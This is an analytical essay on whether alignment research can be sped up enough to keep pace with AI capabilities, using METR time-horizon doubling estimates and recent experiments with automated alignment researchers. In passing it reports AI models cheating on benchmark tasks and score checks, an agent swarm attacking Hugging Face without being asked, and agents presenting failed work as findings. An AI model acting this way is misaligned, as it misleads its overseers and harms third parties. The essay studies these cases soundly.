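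The result was clearer for Stockfish, a chess program that many people have improved over the years, with a λ of 0.39 and a standard error of 0.08. Work on Stockfish resembles machine-learning research more closely than the whole US economy does. But the input was the number of tests run each day, so the result describes the returns to extra experiments more than to extra people.

None of these estimates comes from alignment research. A small field may have more unexplored ideas per person, so its first recruits might duplicate less work than the averages suggest. The estimates are also based mostly on gradual growth, so using them to predict the effect of a sudden 25-fold expansion is a guess.

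The equation also sets no minimum time for work that must be done in sequence, so it implies that enough staff could make any programme arbitrarily short. If two of the five years were serial, finishing in three years would mean doing the other three years' work in one. That would take 4.3 times the staff at a λ of 0.75 and nine times at 0.5, compared with 2 and 2.8 times if none of the work were serial.

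Each extra researcher also costs more than the present average. Erdil and colleagues point out that doubling spending in a large field may not double the effective research, because the money can push up prices and the last people hired may be less productive than the first. If hiring 8.6 times as many researchers raised everyone's pay by half, the annual wage bill would be nearly 13 times as large. Chu and Evans found that researchers in a large field can also be harder to persuade.

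### Were crash programmes an exception?

Some governments have nevertheless sped up research greatly by spending heavily. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942 and tested an atomic bomb 35 months later. President Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing in May 1961, and astronauts landed 98 months later. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December.

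The people running these programmes saved time by overlapping steps that a cautious manager would have taken one after another. The Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of enriching uranium while also producing plutonium, because nobody knew which would work. NASA flew every stage of the Saturn V rocket on its first launch instead of testing them one by one. Vaccine makers overlapped the phases of their clinical trials and began manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. So some steps that seemed to require a fixed order were normally done that way only as a precaution, and the programmes could avoid the wait by accepting more risk or waste.

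Other waits were unavoidable. Physicists at Los Alamos had designed a plutonium bomb that worked like a gun, firing one piece into another. In 1944 they received the first plutonium made in a reactor and discovered that the plutonium would start to react too soon in this design. They needed the reactor to find this out. Vaccine trials also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease, although recruiting tens of thousands of people shortened the wait.

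All three programmes also began after other people had spent years on the basic ideas. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in December 1938, 44 months before the Manhattan Project began. Robert Goddard launched a liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926, 35 years before Kennedy's speech. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published their method of making messenger RNA less likely to provoke inflammation, and by 2017 researchers had learned how to stabilise the spike protein of a related coronavirus. The vaccine took 11 months counting from the virus, but about 15 years counting from that work on RNA.

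The US government began an ambitious campaign against cancer in 1971, before anyone had isolated a human gene that causes it. Treatment has improved a great deal since, but cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year. Crash programmes become famous by succeeding, so the famous ones are a poor sample of what happens when governments spend heavily on a problem.

A crash programme can produce new understanding when it has a precise question and a decisive test. After the gun design failed for plutonium, Los Alamos turned to a bomb that squeezed a ball of the metal from all sides. This was a hard problem in physics as well as engineering, and a large, well-organised group solved it in about a year.

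Parts of alignment research now meet those conditions. A funder could pay ten teams to test interpretability tools on models with planted faults, or to find a training method for debate that critics can't exploit. Each team would know fairly soon whether it had succeeded. It's much less clear how a crash programme to find Soares's missing theory would start, or how anyone would recognise the answer.

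### What limits alignment research now?

A count of staff at 68 organisations found the equivalent of about 620 people working full time on technical AI safety in 2025. That is about twice an estimate of 300 for 2022. The count suggests growth of 21 per cent a year since 2010. It leaves out many researchers at universities and at organisations that don't describe their work as AI safety, and critics said it also missed groups in China. It includes some people who work on security or other topics besides alignment.

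If the workforce has doubled since 2022, research should now be going 1.7 times as fast at a λ of 0.75, 1.4 times at 0.5 and only 1.15 times at 0.2. The number of published safety papers has grown much faster. Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 48 in 2022 and 744 in 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of all the papers they accepted in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, not counting the last of that year's conferences. An AI model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts. The rise shows that many people can move into the field in a few years, though it doesn't necessarily mean that understanding has grown too.

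Most new safety researchers seem to arrive without money from the field's own funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the dedicated safety organisations or funders being tracked. In 2026, only 150 of 954 did. A shortage of grants is therefore not keeping people out of safety research in general, though it may keep them out of subjects that don't suit an ordinary academic career.

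Safety papers are spread very unevenly across subjects. Of 2,328 published since 2019, 657 were on interpretability and 164 on scalable oversight. Only 27 were on agent foundations, which covers the kind of theory that Soares thinks takes longest, and nine were on AI control. Conference counts miss a lot of work in these last two areas because researchers often publish it elsewhere. Even so, an additional researcher is less likely to repeat somebody's work in a subject with a few dozen papers than in one with hundreds.

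Funding is concentrated too. Researchers thanked Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in 120 of these papers, and the next most-thanked philanthropic funder in ten. These acknowledgements don't show how much each funder gave, and companies pay for much of the research themselves. But if one organisation chooses most of the grants, Scherer's worry about leaders' favourite ideas applies to the field as well as to a single laboratory. A second large funder with different opinions might help more than giving the first one the same money.

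A shortage of mentors probably limits research more than a shortage of applicants. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced ones, led 48 of the papers, the most of any organisation, followed by Google DeepMind with 42. The counting method favoured fellowship programmes, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the MATS papers suggest that a good mentor can turn a newcomer into a published researcher fairly quickly. Grants can free mentors from other work, but they can't increase the number of people who already have ten years' experience.

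Computing power limits only some research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that experimental compute may strongly complement research labour, in which case new staff would be of little use without machines to run their experiments. Tests on frontier models also need access that only the companies that build them can give. The early work on superposition and the theory of debate needed very little compute or access to such models.

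The kind of work the money funds also matters. Paying a few sceptics in 2023 to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler methods would probably have saved the field more time than paying researchers to find another thousand features.

Ordinary growth also looks too slow to produce the largest speed-ups in the table. At 21 per cent a year, the field would take about 11 years to become 8.6 times as large and 17 years to become 25 times as large. It could grow faster by recruiting from the rest of machine learning, but 8.6 times as many safety papers as in 2026 would be about 70 per cent of everything those conferences accepted.

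Under a more modest forecast, in which present growth continues, a five-year programme of completely divisible work would take about 3.8 years at a λ of 0.75, or 4.1 years at 0.5.

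## How many doublings remain, and how many months is that?

The most capable public AI models can now complete tasks that take a skilled person about a working week. Tasks that take a working month are about two doublings away, and tasks that take a working year are between five and six. At the latest measured rate, models would reach these lengths about seven months and 20 months after September 2026. Both figures could be wrong by a factor of two or more, and nobody has shown that the danger starts at either length.

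### The latest horizon

In 2026 METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. Testers can locate a model's horizon only if it fails a good number of long tasks. When it passes nearly everything, they have to extend the curve beyond their data to guess where success would fall to 50 per cent. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

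The lengths of the long tasks were uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the rest.

Even time-horizon estimates below 16 hours were imprecise. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if each doubling takes four months.

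METR's next measurement, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, was even less reliable because the model cheated on some of the tasks. According to Metavert, its time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new version includes tasks that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from September, can finish tasks that take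 a person about a working week. Forty hours is therefore the best current starting point, though METR again had to estimate how long people would need for the added tasks.

### Which doubling time?

In METR's January data, the horizon doubled every 196 days counting from 2019, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. METR rounds the longest doubling time to seven months, which was also its original estimate in March 2025. Starting later excludes the slower early years but leaves fewer models for calculating a trend.

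The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2024, it was 109 days on METR's previous set and is 89 days on the new one. The new set raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent, which made the trend from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

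Faisal puts the November figure at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. It falls between the estimates that start in 2023 and 2024, and is close to the four months many people now quote.

### From doublings to months

The calculation is short:

months left = doubling time × log₂(threshold / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of times the current horizon has to double to reach the threshold. Going from 40 hours to 160 takes two doublings, so reaching a working month of 167 hours takes slightly more than two. The table also starts from the 16 hours that METR could measure in May, and uses 2,000 hours for a working year.

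| Current horizon | Threshold | Doublings | Months if each takes 89 days | 3.6 months | 4 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | Week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 16 hours | Month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| 16 hours | Year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 | 25 | 28 | 49 |
| 40 hours | Month (167 hours) | 2.1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 |
| 40 hours | Year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 16 | 20 | 23 | 40 |

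AI has already reached the time horizon in the table's first row. About four months passed between METR's 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview in May and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. That matches the shortest wait in the row, although the two models' time horizons come from different sets of tasks.

If we count from Astra's release in September 2026, models would reach the month-long horizon between March and November 2027, and the year-long horizon between January 2028 and January 2030. The doubling time matters more than the exact threshold. Making the threshold ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings, or 12 months at the November rate, while a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 nearly doubles the time needed to reach any threshold.

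These thresholds are illustrations, because nobody has agreed on a horizon at which danger begins. Companies define their own danger lines in other terms, and the two described here don't correspond to a known number of hours. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a line that Anthropic would cross if its models improved twice as fast as they ever had before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI was plausibly the cause. Anthropic has said it may cross this line imminently, and Cotra, who works at METR but was speaking for herself, thinks it already has. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI has released its first model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

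### Estimates made directly in months

Some people have estimated the months directly, without using the horizon. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the damage was minimal but that a more capable swarm, if equally misaligned, could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

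That suggests a date between March and September 2027. At the November rate, the horizon would have grown from 40 hours to between 130 and 400 hours by then. Amodei's worry therefore corresponds to the month-long threshold rather than the year-long one.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects some even shorter estimates. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said in November that there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

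These warnings come from people with relevant experience, but they aren't independent measurements. Mother Jones describes a small community whose members know one another, and most of them were responding to the same few pieces of evidence. Even within that community, the usual view is that the most extreme risks are a few years away. Christiano was also describing a possibility, not the outcome he thought most likely.

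### How many doublings passed during earlier research?

METR's data also show how much capabilities grew while earlier alignment methods matured. The data begin in February 2019 with GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. The table uses the best model METR had measured at each date. The first two programmes began before 2019, so their counts leave out any earlier doublings.

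| Programme | Months | Horizon at start | Horizon at end | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning, to its first product | 55 | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 2 |
| Debate, to working with frontier models | 69 | 2 seconds | 4 minutes | 7 |
| Circuits programme, to use in a release decision | 66 | 2 seconds | 3 hours | 12 |
| Sparse autoencoders, to use in a release decision | 36 | 36 seconds | 3 hours | 8 |

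Preference learning and the circuits programme took a similar amount of time, but capabilities doubled about six times as often during the circuits programme. Sparse autoencoders took little more than half as long to mature, and capabilities still doubled eight times in that period. Since interpretability first informed a release decision in September 2025, the horizon has doubled almost four more times, and nobody has yet shown that interpretability is reliable.

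*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal steps, the way a thermometer measures temperature. Doubling the time horizon from two seconds to four may have been a much smaller advance than doubling it from 20 hours to 40, or a larger one. Counting doublings is useful for predicting dates on METR's chart, but it can't show that alignment research now has to deal with six times as much change as in 2018.

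If models had a 40-hour horizon when a research programme began, and the programme took 36 months, as sparse autoencoders did, the horizon would double ten times at the November rate. By the end, models could do tasks that take a person 20 working years. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon would reach about 1,400 hours, or some eight working months. The earliest date in Amodei's forecast for reliable interpretability is April 2030. Even at the slowest doubling time in the table, models would reach a year-long horizon a few months before that.

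### Reliability and real work

Several objections to METR's measure would add time. The objections are easy to compare by how many months each would add to the 20 needed to reach a year-long horizon at the November rate.

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, calls the 50 per cent success rate a low bar in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* and points out that there are no data for 95 or 99 per cent. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about four hours at 80 per cent success, a quarter or less of its 50 per cent horizon. Requiring 80 per cent therefore adds at least two doublings, or about seven months.

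Requiring a 99 per cent success rate would add many more doublings than requiring 80 per cent. If the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one, METR's curve implies that the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. Odds of 99 to 1 would then require tasks 1/99 as long as the 50 per cent horizon, or about 24 minutes for a model with a 40-hour horizon. Reaching a year-long horizon at 99 per cent would take 6.6 more doublings than reaching it at 50 per cent, or two more years. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and METR says that testing it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

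Requiring AI to do real work adds more time than requiring an 80 per cent success rate does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares METR's chart with what Google and OpenAI have published about tasks their own researchers give to AI agents. Naam made his own allowance for faulty tools and ambiguous requests, and estimates the 80 per cent horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's tasks would give horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

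Starting from 16 minutes, a model needs 12.9 doublings to reach a working year at 80 per cent success. At the November rate, that takes 46 months instead of 20. Part of the gap arises because the two sources count time differently, as METR's human times are for people new to a project and a specialist might need only a tenth as long. But the gap is large enough to change the comparison with alignment research, because a horizon measured this way would not reach a working year until around autumn 2030.

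Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose slowly between June and October. That would make 46 months too short. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that in March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of tasks that take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35 per cent of tasks that take four to eight hours. They did better on tasks twice as long, so the horizon at a 23 per cent success rate must have more than doubled in seven months.

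However, the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) notes that OpenAI's staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. It also reports a separate check on the trend using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch's own version since late 2024. Naam says that each doubling of the 80 per cent horizon has corresponded to a rise of about five points. At that ratio, the two rates imply doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months, close to METR's. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ratio comes from models that METR had tested.

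These conversions don't work for tasks that depend on judgement. As part of its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. In July METR compared what people and AI agents spend to make the same improvement to a program that trains a small language model. People became cheaper once the budget passed a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models tested, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Newer models may do better, but a long time horizon on well-defined tasks doesn't guarantee good research.

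Some forecasters still expect human-level AI to take decades. For METR's time horizon to take 20 years to reach one working year, the doubling time would have to rise at once to about 43 months, 12 times its present value. It's easier to believe that a model could do year-long tasks on METR's chart and still lack abilities human-level AI would need. The forecasters could then be right about human-level AI, but a model might become dangerous long before it had every human ability.

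### Will the trend bend?

All the figures so far assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the year-long horizon would arrive in 16 months instead of 20. If each took 10 per cent longer, it would arrive in 26 months.

*METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January data, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks that a computer can score. Developers could increase this spending very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it became a large part. If the doubling time went back to seven months, the year-long horizon would be 40 months away. The November measurements show no slowdown yet.

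The evidence for acceleration is newer but harder to check. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main finding that, on the company's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They thought that about 80 per cent of the present acceleration came from the use of AI. If the horizon's growth sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would fall to about two, and models would reach the year-long horizon in 11 months instead of 23. METR's 3.6-month figure may already include some of this acceleration.

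Outsiders can't verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the later one look faster by comparison.

Cotra explains that the acceleration could build on itself, because better models help researchers produce the next models sooner. She estimates that AI must speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double the overall pace, since progress also depends on computing power and each new improvement is harder to find. If this compounding continues, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She doesn't treat that extrapolation as settled, and calls for far more and better evidence. The outcome depends largely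 on whether AI's help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

At least one forecast has already proved too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different measure, the length of task a model can do without writing out its reasoning. In an earlier study with data to April 2026, the researchers' median prediction was that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028. They now estimate that GPT-6 Astra's horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, so it passed seven minutes more than a year early.

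### Harm before the threshold

For some kinds of harm, the time remaining is already zero. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when the longest horizon on METR's chart was about 16 hours. The attack happened during an internal test, so waiting for a public release would have been too late. METR's chart covers public models, and developers often use more capable ones internally before release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, every figure in the table is three months too long for harm that starts inside the company.

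High reliability also matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If the odds of success halve with each doubling of task length, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours would succeed at a 160-hour task, close to a working month, one time in five. Five independent attempts would give it a 67 per cent chance of at least one success. The real chance would be lower, because attempts aren't independent (GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon) and defenders may notice the early failures. But an attacker could still succeed at a month-long task before the 50 per cent horizon reaches a month.

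## Can AI systems do alignment research fast enough?

AI agents can already do some alignment research faster and more cheaply than people, but so far only where a computer can score the results. On open-ended questions, they have done the engineering well but the research badly. Even if they get better at the research, automation will help alignment catch up only if it speeds up alignment research more than it speeds up work on more capable models.

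### Speed and headcount

Faster researchers could shorten a chain of steps that each depend on the one before, because they would finish each step sooner, whereas hiring more researchers can't. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so an AI system that thought at human speed without stopping would do 4.2 times as much. If it also thought 12 times as fast, it would do about 50 times as much, and one of Soares's 25-year pieces of work would take six months.

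Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, use a thought experiment to estimate how much such speed would help. They imagine an AI laboratory with fewer researchers and much less time than a real one, but the same total amount of computation. It might have 500 million chips for about a week, compared with 10 million chips for a year at a normal laboratory. Anyone who expects this laboratory to achieve much less than a normal one should also expect very fast AI researchers to achieve much more. For researchers who work 50 times as fast, a year with 10 million chips is equivalent to 50 years with 200,000 chips.

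The comparison isn't quite symmetrical, because the slow laboratory would do badly partly from two handicaps that don't become advantages when researchers get faster. Ten times as many chips don't make a training run ten times faster, and the laboratory's methods would suit a different ratio of staff to chips. A possible defence of the comparison is that computing power has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless for lack of staff. But the number of experiments near the frontier has grown much less, and that number may be limiting progress.

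Faster thinking doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a human would wait the equivalent of 12.5 years for a three-month training run.

The ten-year programme with two years of serial work would take 2.16 years with 50 times the staff. With the original staff working 50 times as fast, it would take about 1.2 years if half of the serial time is thinking and half is waiting for experiments. If all of the serial time is waiting, it would take 2.16 years, the same as with 50 times the staff. AI labour therefore helps most when the delay comes from missing concepts or slow training of new researchers, and least when it comes from long experiments or questions that need a more capable model.

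### The race condition

Automation speeds up capability research as well, which brings the danger closer. Let S be the months of serial alignment work that remain at today's speed, and T the months until AI becomes dangerous at today's speed. If AI makes alignment research a times as fast and capability research c times as fast, alignment finishes first only if S/a is less than T/c. Rearranged, the condition is:

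a/c > S/T

Suppose alignment needs another 60 months of research, and AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches one month. If models start from a time horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months, they would reach that point in 13.5 months. For alignment to be ready by then, alignment research would have to speed up more than 4.4 times as much as capability research. If AI made both ten times as fast, alignment would take six months and the danger would arrive in less than six weeks.

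The next table gives the ratio needed for other cases. It uses waits of seven and 20 months, which are how long AI systems would take to reach month-long and year-long horizons at the November rate. The amounts of alignment work are illustrative because nobody knows the real figure.

| Serial alignment work left | Danger in 7 months | Danger in 13.5 months | Danger in 20 months |
|---|---|---|---|
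| 24 months | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 60 months | 8.6 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 months | 14 | 7.4 | 5.0 |

Capability research is already speeding up, by a factor of 1.9 at Anthropic, according to METR's staff. If it sped up by that factor again, alignment research in the 13.5-month case would have to go 8.4 times as fast as it does now.

The condition also assumes that both speed-ups begin at once. If useful AI researchers arrived 7.5 months into the 13.5 months, they would have six months to do 52.5 months of work, so they would need to be almost nine times as fast as people even if capability research didn't speed up at all. Carlsmith expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If so, someone would probably have such researchers for at least a while before losing control, but the argument doesn't show how long.

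### Experiments that a computer can score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on training a strong model with a weaker model's judgements. The problem suits automation because success can be measured with one number, the share of the performance gap recovered. The two models had half a billion and four billion parameters, so each training run took less than two hours.

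Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a task that involved predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 per cent in five days. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

The agents shared findings and code through a forum. They improved faster when the researchers gave each of them a different, loosely described starting direction. Without that, most of them soon settled on the same few approaches, which is the duplication that makes λ fall below 1. Step-by-step instructions made them perform worse.

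The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could change one answer, resubmit and see whether its score rose, which revealed the correct label. On a coding task, instead of learning from the weak model's labels, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked. After fixes to the test setting, they found new tricks.

The best method also worked on new mathematics and coding tasks, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point and could have been chance. They suspect they set it up badly. The agents had quickly found a method for small models, but people still had to find out how to make it work on a large one.

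Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their argument relies mostly on the number of agents. But if a training run takes two hours, the agents can do only three runs in sequence in six hours, so they would have little chance to learn from their failures.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it had closed.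 The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if even one of them did not improve.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their best methods closed between 26 per cent of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for exploiting flawed measures of success). For every failure, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

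For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

The comparison favours the agents because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't see its score and try again, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They also found that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Since varied directions had helped in the earlier experiment, it isn't clear how much guidance agents need.

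In another test, closer to what a developer would want, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to correct the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it tried over 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. The result is encouraging, but it covers only the ten failures, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training.

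All this was quick because the tests were short. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, in which case alignment may improve more slowly than capability. In their main experiment, each agent tried about 30 methods one after another. If each test took three days, testing 30 methods would take three months, however fast the agents could think.

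### Research without a score

Much of the work that might need a long serial time has no score for an AI agent to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two questions from finished but unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a further allowance of computing power. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

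They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and run hundreds of experiments without help. Their early hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But the agents gave up the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours.

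Both agents used less than half their budget for model use and stopped with hours to spare. An AI reviewer rejected all of their drafts, partly for the same reasons the human graders later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Faster agents would probably have made the same mistakes sooner. Speed shortens serial research only if the researcher can recognise a failed approach and start again.

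Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, but OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and the weakness may not last. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

If AI systems are better at spotting bad research than at doing good research, developers could improve the agents by training them on the AI reviewers' verdicts. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

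### What stays slow

Suppose AI makes 70 per cent of an alignment programme 50 times as fast, while the other 30 per cent, such as long experiments and human checking, takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.3 + 0.7/50), or 3.2. Sixty months of work would then take 19 months, which would be soon enough if the danger were 20 months away but not if it were 13.5 months away. Even if AI did its 70 per cent instantly, the speed-up would be only 3.3. Finishing in 13.5 months would require a speed-up of 4.4, which would mean reducing the share that AI can't speed up from 30 per cent of the original work to about 20 per cent. Reducing it to 10 per cent would give a speed-up of about 8.4.

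Software companies provide some evidence about what happens when AI speeds up only part of a job. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling code changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many. Total changes had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check.

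The company avoided a queue by relying less on people. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People commented on 21 per cent of changes, down from 39. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues note that this measure misses many kinds of fault.

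Other organisations are under the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes one company's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." An alignment team that fell behind could also stop human review, but it would have more trouble noticing its mistakes, because a flaw in a safety argument doesn't crash a program.

Speeding up an early stage of work can also raise final output by much less. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and autonomous agents brought it to 180 per cent. According to MIT Sloan, this led to only 50 per cent more projects and 30 per cent more releases.

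By Amdahl's law, these figures roughly imply that if one part of a job goes 2.8 times as fast and the whole job produces 1.3 times as much, that part was only about 36 per cent of the job. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller overall gain to human bottlenecks later in the process, and estimate that extra AI effort helps little without more human effort. They also found no increase in total app use, though that may be because people didn't want more apps.

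### Who checks the AI researcher?

Carlsmith wants developers to aim first for an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", after "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Such a system should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and it could help solve the rest of the alignment problem. He thinks this approach might work even if people could never align a superintelligence by themselves.

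Anthropic's experiments are the kind of research he considers easiest to judge, in which a method succeeds if a number goes up. He also trusts people to judge ordinary experiments more than conceptual work, so he would automate experimental research first. AI systems could then run experiments to find better ways of judging the rest, such as whether all the evidence about a model makes a convincing case that it is safe. For example, they could run many experiments on debate, or improve the tools for examining a model's internals.

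The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed at ordinary experimental research, so in mid-2026 even the first part of this plan was some way off. But experts could easily see the agents' failures, which supports Carlsmith's view that people can judge such work.

Conceptual failures could be much harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. They also worry about how people will combine results. Suppose ten AI-written papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is still about 20 per cent. Copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share assumptions,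 and a large number of papers makes the shared assumptions harder to find.

Bowkis and colleagues add that capability researchers can usually measure what they are trying to improve. Alignment researchers can't safely release a powerful model to see whether it causes a disaster, so they have to study substitutes, such as weaker models and artificial tests. This would make capability research easier to automate than alignment research, which is the opposite of what the race condition requires.

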